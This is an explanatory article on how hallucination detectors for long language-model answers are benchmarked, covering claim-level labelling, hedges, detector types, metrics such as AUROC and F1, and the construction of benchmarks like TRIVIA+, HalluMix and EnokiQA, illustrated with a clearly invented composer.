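# Benchmarks and metrics for detecting hallucinations in long answers that mix true, false and uncertain claims

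## Hallucinations, claims and detectors

A hallucination is a statement by a language model that is false or that is not supported by the evidence it should rest on. A hallucination detector scores an answer, or parts of it, for how likely it is to contain such a statement. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need a benchmark, which is a set of answers in which someone has already marked the errors. Building one is fairly simple when each answer is a single name or date, but harder when a model writes several paragraphs that mix a few wrong details with many right ones.

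Long answers are easier to evaluate when they are divided into claims, which are statements that a reader can check as true or false on their own. One sentence can contain several claims. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that says Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature for his novels about alienation and surrealism. This is a mixed answer because the claim about the prize is false (Jon Fosse won it), but Murakami does write such novels.

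### Factuality and faithfulness

Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a supplied source, such as a document to summarize. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which an answer has one without the other. The text in front of the model gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, which is factual but unfaithful. If the model copied 2001 from the text, its answer would be faithful but false. Some benchmarks create this conflict on purpose. For example, part of FaithEval, which *HalluLens* (2025) reviews, supplies passages that contradict common knowledge and counts an answer as correct when it follows the passage. Models often answer from common knowledge instead.

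True but unfaithful statements also occur naturally. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) discuss a news article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but one model's summary and the BBC journalist's own summary both correctly added "2016". Maynez and colleagues still count the year as a hallucination because the article does not support it, though they were willing to accept such additions if they were true. However, when annotators reviewed summaries of 500 articles, over 90% of the hallucinations that introduced outside material were wrong.

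Benchmark makers therefore have to decide what counts as true before anyone labels a claim. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When the user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while one who works on general questions might not. Liu and colleagues ask benchmark makers to specify a reference world (the facts that count), which part of it the model can see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Each claim can then be labeled true, false or unknown.

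Definitions of hallucination differ in how they treat "unknown" claims. Liu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated only if it contains a false claim, so an invented detail that nobody can check isn't counted. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also treats names and dates with insufficient evidence as hallucinated. The same answer can therefore get a higher error rate under the second rule.

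### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones, but these terms have no stable meaning. They are fairly clear in research on summaries. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the article. If a summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, when the article does not mention China, the hallucination is extrinsic. The article neither supports nor contradicts the added claim, which may well be true.

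In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep "intrinsic" for conflicts with the input but define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. They accept that if a model repeats a popular error from that data, the answer is false but not a hallucination. They argue that facts change and people dispute them, whereas the training data give a reference specific to the model. This distinction is reasonable for someone trying to repair a model, but less useful to a reader who wants to know whether an answer is right. Outsiders can also rarely inspect the training data, so *HalluLens* draws its questions from Wikipedia and assumes that most advanced models have trained on it.

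Other authors have mixed the two senses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) counts contradictions of either the training data or external reality as extrinsic, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) does much the same. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) goes back to the supplied context, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with that context and extrinsic if it is unverifiable from it. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses the terms factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. For a benchmark, it is safer to name the reference (the supplied document, the world or the training data) than to rely on "intrinsic" or "extrinsic".

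### A ten-claim answer

Real people make awkward examples, because a reader may know better or the record may change. The composer Ottilie Brandvik is invented. Suppose that she had existed, and that a model gave this account of her life:

> Ottilie Brandvik was born in Bergen in 1871. She studied in Leipzig and wrote three symphonies. Her opera *The Salt Road* opened in 1909, and her sister probably wrote the libretto. She taught at the Bergen conservatory and won the city's music prize in 1912. She probably spent her last years in Copenhagen. She died in 1940.

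The facts about her are a matter of stipulation, and so are the labels:

| No. | Claim | Wording | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brandvik was born in Bergen. | plain | true |
| 2 | She was born in 1871. | plain | true |
| 3 | She studied in Leipzig. | plain | true |
| 4 | She wrote three symphonies. | plain | false (she wrote two) |
| 5 | *The Salt Road* opened in 1909. | plain | true |
| 6 | Her sister wrote the libretto of *The Salt Road*. | hedged | true |
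| 7 | She taught at the Bergen conservatory. | plain | true |
| 8 | She won Bergen's music prize in 1912. | plain | false (she never won it) |
| 9 | She spent her last years in Copenhagen. | hedged | false (she spent them in Bergen) |
| 10 | She died in 1940. | plain | true |

That makes six plain true claims, two plain false ones, one hedged true one and one hedged false one. Dividing an answer into claims is itself a problem, since someone else might count "she wrote an opera" as a separate claim.

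A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain, such as "probably" in claims 6 and 9. The labels for those two claims apply to the statement without the hedge. The table lists the hedge in a separate column because, as Liu and colleagues point out, "X is true" and "X is likely true" are different claims. Their definition excludes statements with a vague "likely" and includes only those that somebody could refute, such as one that gives X a 70% chance. The choice of scoring rule determines how much credit or blame a hedged claim gets.

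### Benchmarks for models and benchmarks for detectors

The term "hallucination benchmark" covers two kinds of test. Huang and colleagues call them evaluation benchmarks, which measure how much a model hallucinates, and detection benchmarks, which measure how well a method finds hallucinations.

Bang and colleagues used the HalluLens benchmark to score 13 models' answers to questions. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of those it answered. Llama-3.1-405B was wrong on only 27% of those it answered, but it declined more than half of the questions. *HalluWorld* (2026), a more recent benchmark that also evaluates models, uses questions about artificial environments whose makers know every fact about them. The best models made few mistakes about what they had directly observed, and more about what they had to remember or work out.

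A detection benchmark tests a detector on answers that have already been written. Chen and colleagues built one, TRIVIA+, from three models' answers to questions with reference texts attached. Human annotators labelled each sentence by whether the text supported it, contradicted it or did not mention it, and a detector has to recover those labels. Answers from a weak model can be useful in such a benchmark because they contain errors to find. A detector's high score is not evidence that the models that wrote the answers rarely hallucinate.

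Grading a model and detecting its hallucinations are easy to confuse because the same software can do both. FActScore, for example, divides a long text into small factual statements, checks each against a knowledge source and reports the percentage that the source supports. The average percentage over many answers is a grade for the model that wrote them. The verdicts on individual statements are a detector's output, and they can be wrong.

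### The main kinds of detector

The most direct way to check an answer is to look up its claims. A detector of this type extracts the claims, searches for evidence on each one, and uses a language model as a judge to decide whether the evidence supports the claim. For claim 4, it would look for a list of Brandvik's works. Obeso and colleagues warn that a single sentence may yield tens of claims, each requiring several searches and calls to a model.

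Detectors that compare repeated samples need no outside evidence. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) is based on the idea that facts a model has learned recur when it answers the same question again, while invented details vary and contradict one another. If Brandvik has two symphonies in one new answer, five in the next and one in another, claim 4 looks doubtful. Semantic entropy is a related measure of how widely the model's probability is spread across groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. Both approaches tend to miss an error that the model repeats every time.

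Token probabilities provide a signal that takes less computation. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A low probability for "three" in claim 4 may reflect uncertainty about the number, but it may also mean the model had several good ways to phrase the sentence. Semantic entropy is designed to remove this second source of uncertainty.

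A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it generates text. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples to recognize which activation patterns accompany errors. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to score every token as the model produced it, so a system can flag a fabricated name before the answer is finished.

The choice of detector depends on how much access a person has to the model. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) divides detectors into white-box methods, which analyse internal states, and black-box methods, which use only generated text. A probe requires activations, so it cannot run on a model available only through a text interface. Huang and colleagues note that token probabilities may also be unavailable there. It is usually still possible to sample several answers to the same prompt.

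### Uncertainty in words and uncertainty in the model

The word "probably" in claim 9 expresses uncertainty in the text itself. Token probabilities and the variation among repeated samples are a different kind of evidence, and they can conflict badly with the stated uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates, none with a hedge. Comparing the replies would have given a detector a strong warning that a reader of any single reply would not have had.

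Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to grading. Most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says it doesn't know. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that training on human feedback rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Models' internal signals look somewhat more reliable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites earlier evidence that larger models have reasonably accurate confidence on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. However, those closed formats require only one decision per question, so the finding may not hold for every clause of a biography.

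### Precision, recall, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a detector ranks the ten Brandvik claims from most to least suspect. Claims 4 and 8, both false, come first. Claims 5 and 2, both true, come next, followed by claim 9, which is false, and then the five remaining claims, all true. For now, claim 9 counts as false like claims 4 and 8, even though it is hedged.

If a user flags the top four claims, two of the flags are right. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 2/4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of false claims that are flagged, here 2/3, or about 0.67. Both depend on how many claims the user flags. Flagging only the top two raises precision to 1 and leaves recall unchanged, while flagging the top five gives a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1.

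AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which some papers shorten to AUC) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a random false claim as more suspect than a random true one, with ties counting as half. Three false claims and seven true ones make 21 pairs. Claims 4 and 8 each outrank all seven true claims, and claim 9 outranks five, so the AUROC is (7 + 7 + 5)/21, or about 0.90, compared with 0.5 for chance. Despite this high score, two of the four claims the detector rated most suspect were true.

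Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.87 for a simple probe on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. Both figures are for names, dates and similar details, which were labeled by a language model with web search. A human annotator who checked 50 items agreed with 84% of the labels, so the labels contain errors.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of 100 claims and about 70 are true, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 50 are true, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Ten claims are far too few to test this, since hardly any would share a confidence level. A detector can also rank claims perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gave each of Brandvik's true claims a 1% chance of being false and each of her false claims a 2% chance, it would have a perfect AUROC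 of 1, but its scores would give the user little reason to doubt any of the claims.

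## Why existing benchmarks miss errors in long answers

Many hallucination benchmarks give each answer a single label. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for questions about the world, which is that an answer counts as hallucinated if at least one claim in it contradicts the reference answer or is a specific false statement, even if the main point is correct. By this rule the Brandvik answer is hallucinated, and it would be even if the number of symphonies were its only mistake.

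Giving each answer a single label works well when the answer makes only one claim, because the label then applies to that claim. It works less well as answers get longer.

### One label for many claims

Suppose that each claim has probability p of being false and that errors are independent of one another. An answer with n claims then contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 3% per claim, this gives:

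| Claims in the answer | Answers with at least one error | Average number of errors in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 60% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 95% | 3.1 |

The model is equally accurate in every row. At 30 claims, the average answer labeled "hallucinated" contains 28.5 true claims, and an answer with one error gets the same label as an answer with twenty. At 100 claims, nearly every answer gets that label, so it gives little information about any of them.

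Treating errors as independent is a simplification, because a model that knows nothing about a composer will probably get several facts about her wrong. Suppose instead that all the errors fall in one answer out of ten, and that 30% of the claims in those answers are false. The overall error rate is still 3% per claim, but only about 10% of 30-claim answers contain an error, with around nine errors in each. An answer-level benchmark would therefore give a hallucination rate of 60% for a model with independent errors and 10% for a model with clustered errors, even though both make the same number of false claims.

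With a single label for the whole answer, a detector can also be marked correct without finding any of the errors. If it flags only the claim that Brandvik was born in Bergen, which is true, its verdict on the answer is still correct.

False alarms accumulate the same way errors do. A detector that checks claims one at a time and wrongly flags 3% of the true ones will reject 60% of flawless 30-claim answers. *HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a test of seven detectors on a benchmark with one label per answer. Two of the detectors check each sentence and reject the whole answer if any fails. On summaries, these two caught almost every bad example but also rejected many good ones. One of them, Bespoke-Minicheck-7B, was right on only 51% of the summaries of government reports, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced set.

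Emery and colleagues blame the loss of context, since a sentence that begins with "she" is hard to check on its own. Accumulating false alarms would produce the same pattern, and their results do not separate the two causes. They work for Quotient AI, whose detector ranked first overall. That detector, the other one that checks sentence by sentence, scored only 60% on the same summaries.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that in question answering, simple signals such as answer length can match complex detectors. The any-error rule, which marks an answer as wrong if any of its claims is false, could contribute to this because longer answers have more chances to contain an error. Suppose half the answers in a benchmark have 10 claims and half have 100, with independent errors at 3% per claim. A detector that only counts words would reach an answer-level AUROC of about 0.86. But it couldn't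 identify which claims were false, because it would give every claim in an answer the same score.

### Short answers are a different test

Many researchers avoid these problems by testing detectors on short answers. *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing* (2026) is a recent example. In its tests on trivia and science questions, models had to answer concisely, and an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer determined whether each reply counted as true or hallucinated. This method takes little effort and gives fairly clean labels, but a detector that does well on one-line replies may do badly on answers several paragraphs long.

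Obeso and colleagues compared short and long answers directly. The short answers came from TriviaQA, and the long ones came from LongFact, whose prompts call for as many specific details as possible, and HealthBench, a set of medical prompts kept out of training. They scored only the name or date that answered each trivia question, but in long answers they scored every name, date and similar detail that their labelling model had picked out.

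The table gives AUROC for answers by Llama-3.1-8B. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's tokens were under the model, and entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The linear probe leaves the model unchanged, while the LoRA probe also trains small adjustments to it.

| Detector | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
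| Perplexity | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Linear probe | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Entropy did slightly better than the linear probe on trivia but scored 0.11 lower on LongFact, so anyone choosing between them by the short-answer test would have picked the worse one for long answers. The drop looks even larger at a fixed rate of false alarms. With one in ten correct items wrongly flagged, entropy caught 86% of the wrong trivia answers but only 29% of the hallucinated details in LongFact. For the larger Llama-3.3-70B, both probes did better than the three uncertainty measures in both settings, but the uncertainty measures still fell from 0.81–0.84 on trivia to about 0.71 on LongFact.

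These tests differ in subject as well as length, and the long-answer labels are noisy. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, their labelling pipeline found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Labelling errors like these would lower the measured AUROC of most detectors. They may also favour the probes, which were trained on labels from the same pipeline and could have learned to reproduce its mistakes. Some of the probes' lead on long answers may therefore be an artefact of the labelling.

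In a second experiment, Obeso and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on one kind of answer works on the other. Using Llama-3.1-8B, they trained some linear probes only on long answers and others only on short ones. On trivia, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on trivia. On LongFact, the probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below those trained on long answers. Training on more short examples improved them but did not close the gap.

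This result is disappointing because short answers take much less work to label. It comes from one model and one pair of datasets, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The direction of the gap still seems plausible, because a trivia answer can be wrong in only one place, so a probe trained on trivia is never trained to find the one wrong detail among forty.

Short-answer benchmarks also make longer answers hard to label, because their reference answers are often only a few words long. If the reference for *The Salt Road* is "1909" and a model correctly adds that Brandvik's sister wrote the libretto, a labeller who treats every claim the reference doesn't support as hallucinated will mark a correct answer as wrong.

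Valjakka and colleagues compared automatic hallucination labels with one human annotator's labels for factual correctness on 900 answers by three small models to questions from TriviaQA and two similar sets. When GPT-5.4 was prompted to judge faithfulness to the reference, it marked as hallucinated 144 of the 147 Mistral-7B answers that the human had judged correct. A prompt that distinguished missing information from contradicted information cut this to 40. Claude Opus 4.7 made only 28 such mistakes with the first prompt and 24 with the second.

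The extra detail seems to be why correct answers were wrongly marked as hallucinated. In a separate test, Valjakka and colleagues removed the elaborations from the answers, and the share of correct answers marked this way fell from 53% to 23%. They have not tested longer answers, but those have more room for true statements that a short reference leaves out.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark together

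If a detector gets 0.94 on one test and 0.74 on another, neither number is the detector's accuracy in general. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, put this formally. They describe a benchmark B by six components:

- D, the distribution of examples
- p, the provenance of the errors, meaning how they got into the answers
- g, the granularity, meaning the unit that carries a label (an answer, a span of text or a claim)
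- L, the set of possible labels
- λ, the rule by which annotators assign a label
- μ, the metric that compares a prediction with the correct label

Each example consists of an input x, an answer y, the available evidence E and a correct label ℓ. The score of a detector d is then:

S(d; B) = the average over D of μ(ℓ̂, ℓ), where ℓ̂ = Π(d(x, y, E))

Π stands for whatever converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs. This may involve choosing a threshold, dividing an answer into claims, mapping a verdict onto particular words, or combining many scores into one. These steps can determine the result, even though they often look like technical details.

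When the detector from the earlier example flags its top four claims in the Brandvik answer, it catches two false claims, raises two false alarms and misses claim 9, the false claim that is hedged. F1, a common metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

| How the benchmark scores the answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim by claim, including hedged claims | F1 of 0.57 |
| Claim by claim, leaving out hedged claims | F1 of 0.67 |
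| One verdict: hallucinated if the detector flags any claim | correct |
| One verdict: hallucinated if the detector flags more than half the claims | wrong |

The detector's flags are the same in all four rows. Leaving out the hedged claims changes the annotation rule, λ. The last two rows have the same label and metric and differ only in Π.

Belikova and Rykov conclude that scores from different benchmarks are directly comparable only when all these parts are sufficiently compatible. They do not define "sufficiently", and their formula cannot predict how much a score will change when one part changes. The formula is useful mainly as a list of things to report. Their experiment covers only the choice of metric for marked spans of text.

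A detector's score can change greatly from one benchmark to another. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a fine-tuned detector reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, whose errors a model wrote on request, but only 66% to 69% on benchmarks of naturally occurring errors. Scores can differ widely even within one task and metric. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) reports that a detector trained on the RAGTruth benchmark scored 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries but 0.36 on another set of summaries. Rankings can change too, as when the detector Patronus Lynx fell from third to fifth in accuracy after Emery and colleagues left the summaries out of HalluMix.

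### The main benchmarks compared

Benchmarks for long answers differ on nearly all of these points. In the table below, the lengths for RAGTruth, Mu-SHROOM and SHAM-Bench come from Huang and Lane, and the length for MUCH comes from *MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025). Tokens are usually somewhat shorter than words. A span is any marked stretch of text, from a word to a sentence.

| Benchmark | Average answer length | Unit labelled | Source of errors | Treatment of hedges |
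|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | varies by task | whole answer | a model asked to hallucinate | not established |
| RAGTruth | 124 to 182 words, by task | span | organic | not established |
| FActScore | biographies; varies with the model | claim | organic | not established |
| LongFact | long; varies with the model | no fixed labels: a set of prompts, used with an automatic claim checker | organic | not established |
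| HalluMix | 11, 32 or 174 tokens, by task | whole answer | mostly relabelled, swapped or mismatched texts | no separate label |
| Mu-SHROOM (English part) | 46 words | span | organic | not established |
| MUCH | 25 tokens | claim | organic | no separate label; refusals count as correct |
| SHAM-Bench | 97 words | span | mostly organic | inherited from six source datasets |

Few benchmarks combine long answers with fine-grained labels. MUCH labels every claim, but its answers are about a sentence long. The summaries in HalluMix are longer, but each has only one label, and HalluMix creates its hallucinated examples by pairing a summary with an unrelated document. Nearly every claim in a mismatched summary is unsupported, so a detector doesn't have to find one wrong detail among many right ones. SHAM-Bench includes some longer texts. The longest come from an older benchmark, FAVABench, and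 average 278 words, but there are only 261 of them.

Even quality control can leave a benchmark with shorter answers. MUCH discarded any answer in which two judges disagreed about a claim, which lowered the average number of claims per answer from about 5.3 to 4.3.

The column on hedges is mostly empty because few people have examined how benchmarks handle them. Belikova and Rykov sort benchmarks by provenance, granularity and type of label, and Chen and colleagues check 23 earlier benchmarks for seven desirable properties, such as human labels and naturally occurring errors. Neither list includes hedging. Chen and colleagues do include long context, but this refers to the documents supplied to the model, which can be long even when the answer is one line.

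In Belikova and Rykov's inventory, TofuEval, a benchmark of dialogue summaries, comes closest to having a rule for hedges. One of its error types covers mistakes of tense or modality, which would include changing "may" to "will". This catches a summary that drops a hedge from its source, but it provides no rule for when a model adds "probably" to its own claim, as in claims 6 and 9 about Brandvik.

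### What claim-level evaluation still lacks

FActScore has scored biographies claim by claim since 2023, which raises the question of what a new benchmark would add.

Testing a detector requires a fixed set of answers with labels that do not depend on a detector. FActScore's automatic verdicts are unsuitable as labels because they come from a detector. If researchers treat them as correct, another detector loses points wherever it is right and FActScore is wrong. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), for example, uses FActScore grades as labels to compare many ways of estimating uncertainty in long answers.

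FActScore also labels each claim only "supported" or "unsupported". A hedged claim such as "Her sister probably wrote the libretto" must get one of these labels, so the score doesn't reflect the doubt the model expressed. Omissions don't affect the percentage either, so a model can keep its score high by saying less.

Few long answers have human-checked labels, and those that do are much alike. HalluEntity contains 157 biographies by GPT-3.5, a model several generations old, with labels on names and similar details. In Huang and Lane's version of it, about 23% of the words are hallucinated, a far higher density than one error in thirty claims. FactualBio is another set of biographies, and its makers labeled each claim true or false by hand. RAGTruth is larger, covers more tasks, and has errors marked by human annotators. However, it tests faithfulness to supplied documents, so its labels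 do not show whether an answer from a model's own memory is true.

*Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest recent attempt, EnokiQA, along with its own detector. EnokiQA has 3,990 answers from seven models, with verdicts on claims and the corresponding spans marked in the text. A language model extracted the claims, and a second model checked them. Compared with two people's labels on a sample of 100 answers, the automatic labels reached an F1 of 0.87 for whole sentences and 0.57 for exact spans. The labels are therefore much better at showing which sentence contains an error than which words are wrong.

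EnokiQA also has a milder form of the problem that Valjakka and colleagues found with short references. The models answered from memory, but the checker compared each claim with a single Wikipedia article and counted it as hallucinated if the article didn't mention it. If Brandvik's article left out her time in Leipzig, claim 3 would get the wrong label. It also isn't clear how long the answers are. Rykov and colleagues report an average of 5,682 characters, but the 1,995 answers in one half of the labelled data contain only 5,474 sentences, or fewer than three each.

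These resources already divide answers into claims, but none yet combines varied long answers by current models, a human-checked true-or-false label for every claim, and a stated rule for hedges.

### When one verdict is enough

A single verdict on the whole answer may be enough for some purposes. Belikova and Rykov say that answer-level benchmarks suit filtering outputs and comparing models overall. If a system can only send or withhold an answer, the location of an error doesn't affect the decision. For example, one invented court case is reason enough to withhold a legal brief.

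A strict rule can also be a reasonable target for a model. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a long answer a score of 1 if every claim in it is correct, and 0 otherwise. It also reports the share of correct claims. This is sensible because a refusal makes no claims and so scores 1 under the strict rule.

Blocking every answer that contains an error also discards true claims, and how many depends on how the errors are spread. In the 30-claim answers with independent errors at 3% per claim, a perfect blocking system would withhold 60% of the answers and, with them, 59% of all true claims. A perfect claim-level detector would let the system delete only the 3% of claims that are false. If the same errors were concentrated in a tenth of the answers, blocking would discard only about 7% of the true claims and would be much easier to defend.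 Answer-level labels can show how many answers a system would block, but not how many true claims it would discard.

Obeso and colleagues built a system that stops and declines to answer as soon as any token's score passes a threshold. They tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers can naturally be given a single verdict. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the system's correct answers.

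A benchmark with claim labels can also test a blocking system, because an answer can be labelled as wrong if any of its claims is false. A benchmark with only answer-level labels can't test claim-level detection unless its answers are labelled again. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification*, averages of the best claim-level detector scores also tracked the overall accuracy of long answers better than methods that score the whole text at once. However, accuracy there meant the share of supported claims, so the result may not carry over to the any-error rule.

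Severity is another reason to label claims separately. Valjakka and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no label on an answer cannot show how bad an error is. A wrong middle name and a wrong drug dose both make an answer "hallucinated", but a hospital would want to block only the answer with the wrong dose. True-or-false labels on claims do not record severity either, but they let someone weight each error later. Whichever kind of label a system needs, its builders should test it on answers as long as the ones it will handle, because the best detector for trivia may not be the best for medical consultations.

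## Choosing questions and collecting answers

A benchmark for hallucination detectors must contain errors, and good models make few of them on well-documented subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, even without web search. At that rate, a benchmark maker would have to label about 50,000 claims to collect 500 false ones. Two graduate students took around ten hours to check some 120 claims about academic papers for Fan and colleagues. At their pace, checking 50,000 claims would take more than 4,000 hours.

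Benchmark makers try to get more errors per hour of labelling. They may ask harder questions, use weaker models, select answers that look suspicious, or create errors deliberately. Each of these methods changes which errors end up in the benchmark, and so which detectors do well on it.

### Organic, provoked and inserted errors

An organic error is one that a model makes while doing a task normally. For example, a model answering a question about Ottilie Brandvik might say she wrote three symphonies when she wrote two. A benchmark maker could get the same false claim by telling a model to write a biography of her with a mistake in it, which gives a provoked error, or by changing "two" to "three" in a correct biography, which gives an inserted error.

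The wording is identical in all three cases, but some may be harder to detect than others. A detector that compares repeated samples will easily catch an inserted "three" if the model reliably gives the right number, but it can miss an organic "three" that the model repeats every time.

Chen and colleagues argue that knowing which answers a model was told to get wrong doesn't give a benchmark's maker reliable labels. A model told to hallucinate sometimes writes something true, and a supposedly correct answer may contain an unprompted error that nobody looked for.

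Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B to detect hallucinations, training it separately for each benchmark. The resulting detectors had an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval's provoked errors, compared with 67.1% on RAGTruth's questions and 66.3% on TRIVIA+.

F1 depends partly on how many of the answers are hallucinated, and HaluEval has the largest share. AUROC does not have this problem:

| Detector | HaluEval (provoked) | RAGTruth (organic) | TRIVIA+ (organic) |
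|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Mistral-7B | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| SelfCheckGPT, using Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.906 | 0.586 | 0.795 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 as judge, no training | 0.815 | 0.825 | 0.766 |

The untrained judge did no better on HaluEval than on RAGTruth, so provoked errors are not always easier to recognize as false. They may instead share a stylistic feature that a trained detector can learn without checking facts. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's hallucinations were separate from its correct answers, while organic hallucinations were mixed in with the correct answers. Training set size could also explain part of the gap, since HaluEval has 20,000 examples and TRIVIA+ has 3,224.

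Inserted errors are useful for checking the labelling. Obeso and colleagues, for example, inserted errors to see how many their pipeline would catch. But inserted errors are a poor choice for the main test set, because a detector that scores well on them may do worse on errors that models make on their own.

### Seven desirable properties

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues checked has all seven of the properties they consider desirable:

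1. The errors are organic.
2. People have verified the test labels.
3. The task involves long supplied texts.
4. The training labels contain realistic mistakes.
5. The hallucinations include both intrinsic and extrinsic ones.
6. Several models wrote the answers.
7. The questions cover several subject areas.

The first two properties matter most for long mixed answers, and Chen and colleagues also treat them as essential. Using several models and subjects is important too, because a detector can otherwise do well by learning patterns specific to one model's answers. Long supplied texts slow labelling without making the answers longer. Realistic mistakes in the training labels help with training robust detectors but do not improve the test. The fifth property, as Chen and colleagues define it, applies only when the model has a text to be faithful to.

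None of the seven properties on the list requires long answers, answers that mix true and false claims, hedges, or a label for each claim. Chen and colleagues accept that fine-grained labels may also be desirable.

### How Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues say TRIVIA+ was the first benchmark to have all seven properties. Its questions and reference texts come from five public datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. The answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model from 2024 that they cannot name for legal reasons. Of the 3,224 answers, 1,123 (35%) are unfaithful to their reference texts.

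The errors in TRIVIA+ are less varied than its list of sources suggests. About 60% of the unfaithful answers are to questions from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or arithmetic, and Mixtral wrote about 64% of the unfaithful answers. A detector that finds Mixtral's arithmetic errors could therefore do well on TRIVIA+ and still miss other kinds of error, such as an invented music prize.

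To avoid labelling thousands of correct answers, Chen and colleagues first put the questions to the commercial model. They kept those where its answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference answer. ROUGE measures how many words or phrases two texts share. The other two models then answered the same questions.

This filter probably biases the sample against the errors that matter most in mixed answers. If the reference is "The Salt Road opened in 1909" and the model writes "The Salt Road opened in 1908", five of the six words match, for a score of about 0.83, so the filter would discard the question even though the answer is wrong. The filter can also keep correct answers just because they are long. If the reference is "1909" and the model gives that year in a 40-word reply, a version of ROUGE that penalizes extra words gives a score of about 0.05.

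Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have too few subtle errors, but they argue that the filter did not make the hallucinations easier to detect. They compared answers scoring below 0.01 with answers scoring between 0.01 and 0.1, and each detector's AUROC differed by about 0.05 or less. But both groups had passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on errors with an overlap of 0.8, such as the wrong year for *The Salt Road*. Testing that would require labeling a random sample of unfiltered answers.

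Besides the three sentence labels described earlier, the eighteen trained annotators could choose "supplementary" for remarks such as "this is based on the article". They could not rely on outside knowledge about specific people or events. For example, one answer in their guidelines correctly calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar, but the label is "not mentioned" because the article does not state his job.

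In the first round, two annotators labelled each answer, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. Chen and colleagues then removed the weakest annotators using the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's error rate from the pattern of disagreements. In the second round, three of the remaining annotators labelled each answer. At the end of training, an individual annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were correct 89% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 on answers with three independent votes.

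Chen and colleagues gave each answer the strictest of its sentence labels. In their example, a three-sentence answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gets the dates and place right but includes a casualty figure that isn't in the text, so the whole answer counts as unfaithful. For research on mixed answers, the sentence labels, which they have said they will release, could be more useful than the official answer labels. Even the sentence labels are fairly coarse, because the sentence with the unsupported casualty figure also correctly names the place.

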